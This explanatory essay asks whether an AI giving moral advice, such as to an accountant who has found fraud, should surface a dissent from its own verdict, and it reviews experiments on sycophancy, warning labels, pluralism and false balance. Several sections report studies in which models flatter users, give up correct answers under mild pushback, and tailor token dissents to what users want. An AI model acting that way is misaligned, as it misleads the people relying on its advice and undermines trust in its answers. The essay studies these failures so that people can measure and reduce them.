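| Range | Limited to views that appear in the sample | A little wider, with many shared gaps | Widest, if the instructions supply human concerns |
| Cost | Several answers and a summary | At least one more answer, and more if the other model agrees | One more passage of text |

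Resampling takes moderately more time and much more computing. In Kirchhof and colleagues' tests, one answer took 1.56 seconds on average, while ten samples and a summary took 3.65 seconds. The time rose much less than tenfold, presumably because a computer can generate the samples in parallel, but it still has to generate all of them. Longer answers about a moral problem would take more time and computing. Instructing the model to write a dissent takes less of both, though a developer who drafts several and checks their facts would lose some of that advantage.

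No method does well on everything, but a system could combine them. It could first sample ten answers to see whether the model ever recommends silence. If it does, a capable model could write the best case for that view, starting from the minority answers. If it doesn't, the system could still write an opposing case from concerns people raise in similar situations. The accountant should be able to tell these apart. "In three of ten attempts, I advised silence" gives her information about the model's verdict, whereas "I always advised reporting, but here is the best case against" gives her only an argument to consider.

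Labeling a dissent "written on request" may make it less useful. In Nemeth's experiments, people who knew that someone had requested the dissent defended their own view more and came up with fewer ideas. If users react to a model in the same way, the label could make the accountant surer of what she already thought. It may not have this effect, since people in Lu and colleagues' experiment responded alike to second opinions from a person and from an AI. Researchers could test this by showing people the same dissent with different accounts of its origin, then asking them to list their thoughts as Nemeth did.

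## Does surfacing dissent reduce sycophancy or feed it?

A model that dissents from its own conclusion may still be agreeing with the user. Suppose a model advises the accountant who found her managers' fraud to report it, then adds the case for staying silent. If she already wants to stay silent, the advice goes against her wishes but the dissent supports them. The dissent challenges her only if she already wants to report the fraud.

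| | Verdict alone: "Report the fraud" | Verdict with a dissent |
|---|---|---|
| She already wants to report it | She hears only her own view | She also has to face the case against it |
| She already wants to stay silent | She hears only the opposing view | She also gets an argument for what she already thought |

When the user agrees with the model's conclusion, a dissent gives her a reason to question it where she would otherwise get only approval. When she disagrees, the effect is harder to judge. She may have sound reasons to hesitate, which the dissent can help her state, or she may be frightened and looking for an excuse, which the dissent gives her. Even then, the dissent is sycophantic only if the model wrote it, or gave it more weight, because she wanted to hear it. The model might have given the same dissent to everybody.

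### What uncritical agreement does

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) tested how agreement from an AI affects people in real disputes. In one experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The differences were larger, at about 62% and 28%, when 804 other people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply.

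In both experiments, people rated the affirming model's answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also had trouble noticing the bias. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated both versions equally objective, and sycophantic replies often used neutral, academic language. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o praised their "intention to clean up" and blamed the park.

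These experiments compared an agreeing AI with a critical one, and neither included a group that decided without AI, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a milder comparison, a neutral AI that presented several perspectives. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did.

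Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Adding a dissent on that person's behalf might help, because the user would at least read the other side.

### Would a dissent work better than a warning?

A simpler remedy is to warn people that the model may flatter them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic model. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation that identified the chatbot as AI, warned that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such validation could harm their relationships and well-being.

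The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The warning about validation lowered moral trust in the model by 0.18 standard deviations, perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the likelihood of returning by 0.15. But it did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The warning may still have had a small benefit, because the estimates are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.19 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth finding.

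A warning of this kind gives people a reason to distrust the model but no reason to change their minds. The accountant could learn that the model tends to agree with its users and still not know what the model had left out. Warnings also did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through those feelings. They propose building multiple perspectives into the model's answers but did not test this.

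*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, but labelling it as AI did not. People's support for a policy rose by about 13 points out of 100 after they talked to the chatbot, with or without the label. Telling the accountant which side the model favours may therefore help her more than a general warning would.

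The best evidence that arguments matter more than labels comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest their savings. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to an AI for about three minutes. The AI was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The gap between their decisions was about one standard deviation without AI, and the conversations reduced it by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

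Conlon and Schwardmann then told the AI to be more sycophantic. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the AI no longer brought people significantly closer together. Across the tasks, this share predicted people's decisions better than the AI's flattery or expressions of agreement did. This supports adding real opposing arguments even to an answer that agrees with the user.

The result may not carry over to the accountant. An argument with a friend might threaten someone's self-image in a way that dividing a few dollars does not, although the AI narrowed the gap about as much on tasks with a moral side as on the others. People who move closer together also don't necessarily make better decisions. Accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with correct answers, but most of the tasks depended partly on what people wanted.

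Presenting several perspectives may not challenge users enough. In a three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, presented several perspectives or argued against them. Those whose AI agreed with them felt more certain of their views than those whose AI argued against them, but not significantly more certain than those whose AI presented several perspectives.

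### When users read a dissent selectively

People tend to interpret new information in ways that favour what they already believe, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that this makes an agreeable model more dangerous, because users often don't notice that their question already contains the answer they want. Confirmation bias could also affect how people read a dissent. Suppose a model advises an accountant to report a fraud, but includes the case for staying silent. An accountant who already wants to report it may skim that case, while one who wants to stay silent may treat it as the real advice.

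Suppose the case for reporting would move an open-minded reader 3 units towards reporting, and the dissent would move her 2 units back. Suppose also that two accountants give half weight to any argument against what they already think. The table shows how far each accountant would move, with positive numbers meaning towards reporting.

| Answer | Accountant who wants to report | Accountant who wants to stay silent | Growth in the gap between them |
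|---|---|---|---|
| Both are told to report, with no dissent | +3 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both are told to report, with the same dissent | +2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Each hears only the case for her own view | +3 | −2 | 5 |

More generally, if v is the strength of the case for the verdict, w the strength of the dissent, and k the share of its weight that an unwelcome argument keeps, the gap grows by

(1 − k)(v + w)

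with a dissent and by (1 − k)v without one. A dissent widens the gap only if people discount unwelcome arguments. When k is 1, both accountants move equally and the gap stays the same.

In this example, the dissent moves the reluctant accountant slightly further from the verdict than she was before she asked. It leaves the two further apart than a firm verdict would, but much closer than flattering each of them would. For many models, flattery is probably the more realistic comparison, since half of those Pradhan and colleagues tested mostly followed the user's opinion on policy. On a value question, though, a wider gap doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake.

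Researchers do not yet seem to have tested how selectively people read a model's dissent from its own verdict, and the related evidence is mixed. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) cites research in which models persuaded people more when the two shared values, and sometimes pushed people the other way when they didn't. A user who dislikes the verdict may therefore distrust the case for it and turn to the dissent. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's decisions converged more when the AI gave a larger share of unwelcome arguments, so people did not simply ignore those arguments.

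### When a model should change its verdict

The accountant may answer the model's advice with an argument of her own, or just repeat that she would rather stay silent. A model that never changes its verdict would be as poor an adviser as one that always gives in. Some researchers separate the two kinds of yielding by their results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a change under pressure from a wrong answer to a right one is "progressive", and a change from right to wrong is "regressive".

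On a contested value question, there is no right answer to check against, so whether the model should change its answer depends on the reason for the change. The model should reconsider if the accountant mentions a fact it didn't know or a consideration it missed. It should also consider what she says matters to her, since she will live with the consequences. If she says she is the only earner in her family, the model has a reason to give more weight to her job, but repeating that she still thinks she should stay silent doesn't give it a new reason.

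Models don't reliably follow this rule. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded how strongly each favoured one option or the other on a seven-point scale. It then presented an opposing view and measured how far the model's answer moved. The models closed 30% to 50% of the distance when that view was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. Differences in how persuasive the arguments were did not explain this. A model that recommends going to the regulator might therefore move further towards "raise it inside the company first" than towards "say nothing", even if the arguments were equally good.

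The supposed source of a position also affected how often models adopted it. When the researchers told GPT-4o that a position it hadn't originally favoured was its own earlier answer, it adopted that position 91% of the time. The rate was 44% when they attributed the position to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. The effect was much smaller in newer models, but they still adopted a position more often when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as another AI's.

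This creates a risk that a model will abandon its verdict when a user repeats the dissent it surfaced. If the accountant writes back, "Your own argument for silence convinced me", she has given no new reason, but because the model did write that argument, it may treat the view as a position it already holds. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models gave up correct answers more often when told that a counterargument was their own earlier work. Developers should therefore test whether adding a dissent makes the verdict easier to overturn in the next message.

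Wang and Koch also had three copies of each model argue for or against its first answer. Two weaker models lost confidence steadily as more copies opposed them. Five stronger models held firm when two of the three copies opposed them, and some became more confident than when all three supported them. GPT-4o became 27 percentage points more likely to give its first answer when one copy supported it and two opposed it, but only 13 points more likely when all three supported it. When all three opposed it, it became 15 points less likely to give that answer.

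The researchers conclude that closeness, ownership and "headcount are not forms of evidence". That is true of the peers in their study, which were copies of one model arguing for assigned positions, but agreement among independent advisers is some evidence. If the accountant says three friends think she should stay silent, the model should ask what they know about the accounts.

Huang and Zhang (2026) show in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* why a single sycophancy score can mislead. They asked eleven leading models to judge 240 short moral stories, then added one line of pushback from the user and asked again. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so the researchers also repeated each conversation without the pushback and subtracted the rate at which the answer changed.

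Models differed in which kind of pushback changed their verdicts more often. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Testing only with a stated opposite view could therefore miss a model that gives way to mild doubt.

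Models were also much easier to sway on questions where their own answers were divided. For Claude Sonnet 5, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by about 26 points overall, but by 92 points on the ten stories where its answers were most divided. Dissent is most appropriate on these close questions, so the model is most likely to surface it where its verdict is least stable. A nearly undecided model should need less evidence to change its mind, but a stranger's opinion, given without reasons, is very little evidence.

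Huang and Zhang used arithmetic questions to distinguish models correcting their errors from models giving in to pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. It changed many answers, usually correctly, and around nine in ten of its replies with working reached the correct answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a fairly confident opposing opinion and showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

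On a moral question, the model could show its working by naming the fact, consideration or priority that changed its verdict. If it can't name one, it should keep its original verdict. The accountant would still need to check the reason, since a model could invent one to justify agreeing with her.

### How a dissent can become sycophantic

A model can use dissent to please the user while appearing to challenge her. A token objection, such as that some people would call reporting disloyal, can make praise look balanced. Counting objections wouldn't reveal this, since 38% of the arguments in Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations opposed the user's leaning, yet the advice was slanted. That advice still brought people closer together, so a weak objection may be better than none.

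A model can also choose the dissent to suit the user. Suppose it advises both accountants to report. The one who already wants to report gets a vague objection about loyalty, while the one who wants to stay silent gets a detailed case about her family's income and the accounts she hasn't seen. Each can then easily keep her original view. A developer could cause this by accident if its system drafted several dissents and learned to show the ones that users rated highest.

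Finally, the model can soften its verdict until the dissent looks like the real answer. It might tell the reluctant accountant that she "should probably report this at some point", then explain for three paragraphs why nobody could blame her for waiting. A reviewer who looked only at the verdict would record "report" and miss that she would probably read the answer as permission to do nothing.

User ratings would do little to discourage any of this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective AI 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect, on a five-point scale, than an ordinary AI and two sycophantic ones, and they were less satisfied with it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. But Conlon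 and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Changing how people rate answers may not be enough. Yang and colleagues followed three open models through their training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before they were trained on human preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. If larger models develop in the same way, developers will also need to check their example answers, because examples with token objections could teach a model to write them.

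### A test with opposite leanings

A developer can rarely identify a sycophantic dissent from one answer, but can look for one by asking the same question with the user leaning in opposite directions, as Pradhan and colleagues did. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with 102 other models, using thirty decisions with two leanings each, and found that every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yang and colleagues used pairs of posts that described the same conflict from each party's point of view, and counted a model as sycophantic if it told both parties they had done nothing wrong. These tests measure whether a model sides with the user, so a developer testing surfaced dissent would also need to compare the dissents themselves.

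For the accountant's question, the test could work like this:

1. Write out the facts once: the false bills, the confidentiality agreement and the part of the accounts she has seen.
2. Make three versions that differ in one sentence. One has no leaning, one adds "I'm leaning towards reporting it" and one adds "I'm leaning towards staying silent".
3. Collect many answers to each version, starting a new conversation every time.
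4. Remove any mention of the user's leaning from the answers and give them to reviewers. They record the verdict, the objections in the dissent and the share of the arguments that favour reporting.

The table shows what an invented model might do.

| | Leaning towards reporting | Leaning towards silence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommend reporting | 92 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Dissents that mention the accounts she hasn't seen | 20 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
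| Average share of arguments that favour reporting | 80% | 45% |

This model would pass a test that checked only its verdict, but it mostly withholds its strongest objection from the enthusiastic accountant, who needs to hear it, and gives it to the one who is already reluctant. The proportion of arguments for and against also changes, although the facts are identical. The version in which the accountant has no leaning would show whether the model adds objections when users are reluctant, omits them when users are enthusiastic, or does both.

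A few answers to each version would not be enough. If a model recommended reporting in 14 of 20 answers to one version and 10 of 20 to the other, the gap would be 20 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 100 answers to each version and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 7 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

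Not every difference would be sycophantic. A model might give a stronger dissent to the accountant who wants to report, assuming she is less likely to have thought of the objections. This would be the opposite of flattery, and some human advisers do it deliberately. But two people with the same facts would then get different impressions of how close the question is because of their leanings, which are not evidence about the fraud. It is safer to give both the same dissent and let either ask for more.

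The test also needs a version in which the answer should change, because otherwise a model that ignored everything the user wrote would pass. The accountant could add that she has found a subcontractor's records showing the work took place. The model should then withdraw its advice to report, whichever way she leans. If she adds instead that she is the only earner in her family, the advice might stay the same, but the dissent should give her job more weight, again whichever way she leans.

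## When should an AI show its dissent, and when leave it out?

Giving every user the same dissent prevents flattery, but a developer still has to decide which answers need one. Depending on the question, it may be better for a model to add a dissent to its verdict, give a range of views without a verdict, or give the verdict alone. The choice matters because a model's moral advice can change people's views for weeks.

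### How far a model can shift moral views

An early experiment in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice but still influenced people's judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The experiment had 767 participants (bidt, *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*), and 80% of them said the advice had not influenced them (Scimex, *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*). Some were presumably right, but as a group they tended to agree with whichever statement they had read.

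Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether such influence lasts. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from deontological principles, which forbid some harmful acts whatever the benefits, and another from utilitarian principles, which favour the act with the best overall results. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, in about 49 exchanges each, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

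In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best outcome, so the deontological and utilitarian principles conflicted. In the other half, a similar act would do less good, and both principles opposed it. Comparing the answers let the researchers score each person's inclination toward each principle separately.

The two groups started almost identical. Right after the conversations, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, with each group leaning the same way as the model it had talked to. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The first gap had shrunk by about two-fifths, which is more than the "slight" decay Lyu and colleagues describe. Even so, half a standard deviation is a large effect two weeks after talking to a chatbot.

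The experiment may overstate how much ordinary advice influences people, because the model's arguments all relied on one principle across 20 dilemmas in a row. The dilemmas were also the same each time, so some people may have remembered their answers rather than absorbed the principle.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological model were 0.77 standard deviations more deontological, and people who talked to the utilitarian model were 0.67 more utilitarian. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. The researchers linked the rise in deontological inclination to lower support for nearly all of them, although the models had not tried to persuade anyone about policy. They found no such link for the rise in utilitarian inclination.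 The policy evidence is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the models but not the inclinations that supposedly changed people's views.

None of these experiments included a dissent. They show an influence that a dissent might counteract, but not whether it would.

### Why add a dissent

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for hearing the other side in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. Someone who doesn't know the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion. If she takes a side anyway, she is following an authority or her own inclination. An accountant who reports her managers' fraud only because a model told her to is in this position. The advice may be right, but she couldn't explain why staying silent would have been worse.

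Mill made an exception for mathematics, where there is nothing to say for the wrong side. In morals, politics and the business of life, he thought that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the apparent case for its rivals. He also thought that conflicting opinions usually each contain part of the truth. For example, the argument that the accountant should stay silent may have the wrong conclusion but still be right that she should see the rest of the accounts first.

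Mill anticipated an objection that an AI developer might raise today, that ordinary people don't need to hear every difficulty as long as experts can answer them. On this view, a model could consider the case for silence in its private reasoning and show the accountant only the result. Mill compared this attitude to the Catholic Church's practice of letting trusted clergy read heretical books while keeping them from everyone else. He replied that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory unless objectors have a chance to show that it isn't. The accountant is well placed to challenge the model's answer because she knows which accounts she has seen, which the model has no record of.

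The best reply to Mill uses his own conditions for hearing dissent. He thought people had to hear opposing arguments from someone who believed them, and that it was not enough to hear them from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. A model that writes both the verdict and the dissent is in the teacher's position. Where there were no real opponents, Mill accepted the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up" as a substitute. But Nemeth's experiments suggest that an assigned critic stimulates less thought than a sincere one.

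Mill also admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and he expected calmer bystanders to benefit instead. The accountant is not a bystander, because their job is at risk. And Mill was defending a lifetime of open debate, which is much more than reading one paragraph of dissent once. In the hotel review experiment, dissents led people to reject good advice almost as much as bad advice. Mill gives a strong reason to want people to understand the opposing case, but a single dissent may not be enough for that.

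### Why give a range of views and no verdict

If a recommendation can sway people by itself, a dissent added afterwards may come too late. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* therefore proposes that models act as "faithful mirrors of society". A model would summarise the views of simulated people and report how well the summary represents the chosen population, and the user could switch to a different population. The accountant might start with the views of auditors, then ask for those of people who had reported fraud at their own workplaces.

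Simulating a whole population for every question would be slow. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, proved that a much smaller set of simulated people can represent a population in approximate proportion to its views, and that a model needs to consult only a few of them for each question. The proof covers only the choice of whom to simulate and consult, so it doesn't guarantee that a simulated auditor would answer like a real one.

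*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposed a related goal called Overton pluralism, in which a reply includes every reasonable answer. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.

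Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how close models come to this. They asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contested questions, three questions per person. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. A reply covered a viewpoint if the group that held it gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for each question was

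coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found.

On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. A reply that covered only two of them would score 0.33, even if about two-thirds of participants held one of those two.

The models averaged 0.39, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented. Covering a single viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, and pooling the best replies from all eight models would have scored 0.69. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. A low score also doesn't always mean that a model left views out, because a reply that gave one fair sentence to each of six views might leave all six groups feeling poorly represented.

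A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second measure:

validity = presented views that people hold or find defensible ÷ all views presented.

If people hold six views and a model presents four, three of which match theirs, coverage (the share of people's views that the model presents) is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and validity (the share of the model's views that people hold) is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Validity is the more useful measure for a dissent, which needs to present only one serious view.

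*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views once the user's belief was known, so sycophancy can narrow the range of views as well as change a verdict. Covering a range of views does not guarantee neutrality, however. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with higher coverage tended to be those that people in another study had judged more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, chance could explain that. But a bland centrist reply can easily seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

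Critics of this policy can also point out that someone has to choose the population and decide which answers are reasonable. Those choices influence the user less visibly than a plain recommendation would, and the user may find them harder to question. The accountant also asked what she should do, and frank advice that she is free to reject leaves the decision with her.

### Why give the verdict alone

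A verdict alone is the quickest to read and the hardest to misunderstand. It also avoids false balance, which can mislead people even when they can see the correct figures. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed this with the views of leading economists.

Each of 393 participants read one statement about economics and the exact percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. Nearly all the economists agreed with two of the statements. For instance, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The panel was divided on the other two. For instance, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder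 for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

The two comments made people see less agreement among the economists on the near-unanimous statements, and made them less likely to think the agreement was strong enough to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments made little difference to how much agreement people saw.

Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film, and some also saw extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews. The extracts made it harder to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was modest in the first two experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59), where participants had to rate each extract and so had to read it. A model's dissent may run to a full paragraph, so it could distort judgment more than a one-line quotation.

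Sorensen and colleagues suggest countering false balance by stating the support or certainty behind each answer, but Koehler's participants had precise figures and were still misled. Still, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the expert consensus. These findings are compatible, because a statement can reduce the distortion without removing it. Koehler gave everyone the figures, so his experiments couldn't show how much they helped.

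Koehler's evidence is a good reason to leave dissents out of answers to settled factual questions. It is a much weaker reason to omit them on contested ones, where quoting both sides barely changed the impression of agreement. On those questions, a verdict alone may mislead by suggesting more agreement than there is. If a model had answered only "yes" to the minimum wage question, its user would not have learned that the economists were almost evenly split. Koehler also chose topics on which few participants would have strong opinions, so people may react differently to a moral question they care about.

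### A rule with four variables

The best policy depends on the question, and four things can help a developer choose one: how contested the question is among informed people, how strong the best dissent is, how serious a mistake would be, and how much of the user's time and attention the dissent would take. The rule that follows is an untested proposal.

A dissent can help the user reject a bad verdict, but it can also turn her away from a good one. Suppose that p is the chance that the verdict is bad for her, meaning that it rests on a false fact, a missed consideration or a priority she would reject on reflection. Let g be the chance that the dissent stops her from following a bad verdict, and h the chance that it stops her from following a good one. If B is the harm of following a bad verdict, C the harm of rejecting a good one and t the cost of reading, the dissent is worth showing when

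p × g × B > (1 − p) × h × C + t.

When informed people disagree, p is larger because any one verdict is more likely to clash with the user's considered priorities. A strong dissent that the user can check raises g more than h. The stakes determine B and C.

In the hotel review experiment, dissent stopped people from following about 11.5% of bad verdicts (g) and 10.5% of good ones (h). If both mistakes are equally harmful, and ignoring the time it takes to read, a dissent like that is worthwhile only if the verdict has at least a 48% chance of being wrong. If following a bad verdict does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the threshold falls to about 15%. A better dissent, which stopped people from following 30% of bad verdicts but only 5% of good ones, would lower the threshold to 14% even with equal harms.

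Nobody can put exact numbers on the accountant's decision, and the formula leaves out Mill's benefit of understanding one's own choice. It still shows why a developer shouldn't add dissents to everything, quite apart from the fact that a dissent on every answer would stop working as a warning. In practice, the developer could follow these steps:

1. **Separate facts from values.** If informed people agree on a factual point, state it with the evidence and don't add a dissent to it.
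2. **Look for a serious dissent on the rest.** It should be a view that some informed people hold, and it should survive a check of its facts. If there isn't one, give the verdict alone.
3. **Consider the cost of a mistake.** Show the dissent if following a bad verdict would do serious harm or be hard to undo. Otherwise, offer it.
4. **Consider the user's situation.** If she has little time or attention, reduce the dissent to its most important sentence.

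The first step refers to informed people rather than the public because popular beliefs can be wrong. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can count as reasonable because a large part of the population supports it. Koehler notes that many Americans doubted climate change was happening when about 97% of scientific reports supported human-caused warming. If public disagreement were enough to justify a dissent, a model would write dissents from well-established facts.

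On political questions, the better default is to present a range of views without a verdict, partly because a mistake could mean one model giving millions of voters the same opinion. OpenAI already takes this approach in its rules. If a human columnist has a slant, readers can find other columnists with different ones. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a widely used model with a consistent slant could move many people in the same direction, including on policies it never mentioned. But a user who asks for a recommendation on a personal decision should get one.

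### Four cases

The table applies the rule to four questions. The judgements in it are proposals too.

| Question | Do informed people disagree? | Best dissent | Cost of a mistake | Cost of reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I report my managers' fraud? | Yes | Strong | High, and hard to undo | Low | Verdict with a dissent |
| Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | No | Weak | High | Low | Verdict alone, with evidence |
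| Should my country replace fuel-economy rules with a carbon tax? | On fairness, but hardly on cost | Strong on fairness | High, and shared by everyone | Low | The settled fact, then a range of views |
| Would it be wrong to take my children to my sister's tonight? (from a frightened parent) | Hardly | Weak | High | High | Verdict alone |

The accountant's question meets every condition for a full dissent. She can't take back an accusation, she probably has a few days to think, and the best objection points to accounts she can look for. If she asked instead whether to mention a colleague's slightly inflated taxi claim, the model could give its verdict and offer to explain the other side.

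If an AI added a dissent to its answer on whether vaccines cause autism, it would present a discredited claim as if it might be true. The user might still want to know why people believed the claim, and a good answer could explain how researchers ruled it out. That explanation wouldn't be a dissent, because it ends by rejecting the claim. Mill wanted such explanations even in science, where he thought people don't understand their own theory until they know why its rival is wrong.

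The carbon tax question involves both a factual claim, on which nearly all economists agree, and a choice about who should pay. The model should say that the tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions, then set out the main views on whether it would be fair to people such as those in the countryside who have to drive. If the user asks for a recommendation, the model can give one with a dissent, which should accept the economists' finding about cost and argue from fairness.

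Participants in Koehler's study could easily have mistaken two of the dissenting comments for disputes about the economics. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax said that no sufficient tax was feasible worldwide, which doesn't contradict the claim that a tax is cheaper. The economist who dissented on a statement about higher taxi fares at busy times wrote that the idea was probably good policy but some people would lose. A model can prevent this confusion by identifying which part of its answer the dissenter disputes.

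The frightened parent writes late at night that her husband has been smashing things. She needs to hear that she may leave, and what to do if she is in immediate danger. Models may be poor at giving this kind of permission. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared relationship advice from an online community with advice from models. The community used phrases that authorise action, such as "you can leave", about five times as often as phrases that only validate feelings. Models used validating phrases, such as "you deserve a partner who respects you", about four times as often as authorising ones. The comparison covers only language, not what happened to the people who asked, and strangers online may be too quick to recommend leaving. But a frightened person who asks whether she may leave could easily read a sympathetic but evasive reply as a no.

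A dissent arguing for keeping the family together would make this worse. The advice itself should cover practical risks, such as her husband finding out that she is leaving. Whether to end the marriage is a different question that she can ask later, and a dissent might help her with it.

A user's distress alone is not a reason for an AI to leave out a dissent. Suppose a man has an hour to decide whether doctors should stop treating his dying father. Informed people disagree about such cases, and he can't reverse the decision. He may not be able to take in two full arguments, but the AI could give him one sentence: "Some families ask for another day to be sure, so you could ask the doctor whether waiting would cause your father pain." This tells him the most important opposing point and gives him a way to act on it.

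### How to present a dissent

The model should label a dissent as coming from its own minority answers, other people's views or an instruction to argue the other side. If the dissent reports other people's views, real people should hold them, which is what measuring validity is meant to check. Mill's preference for sincere opponents suggests presenting those people's own words where possible, for example by linking to an account by someone who stayed silent about fraud and explains why.

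*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes expressing disagreement through separate voices. In the prototype, one model plays four parrots: one questions the user's assumptions, one rebuts arguments, one suggests alternatives and one points out fallacies. When a user wants to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone because all their friends have one, the parrots ask whether the old phone still works and point out that popularity is a weak argument. The proposal rests on a few sample conversations, not an experiment with users, and four named voices could make one model look like four independent advisers. Its most useful idea for the accountant is to ask a question before advising, such as how much of the accounts she has seen.

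The model should also explain how much weight it gives the dissent. A figure such as "seven of my ten answers recommended reporting" is useful, but Koehler's results suggest that people won't fully adjust for it. The model could add which consideration was decisive and what would change its verdict. The accountant would learn more from "I would advise waiting if a subcontractor might have done the work" than from a percentage.

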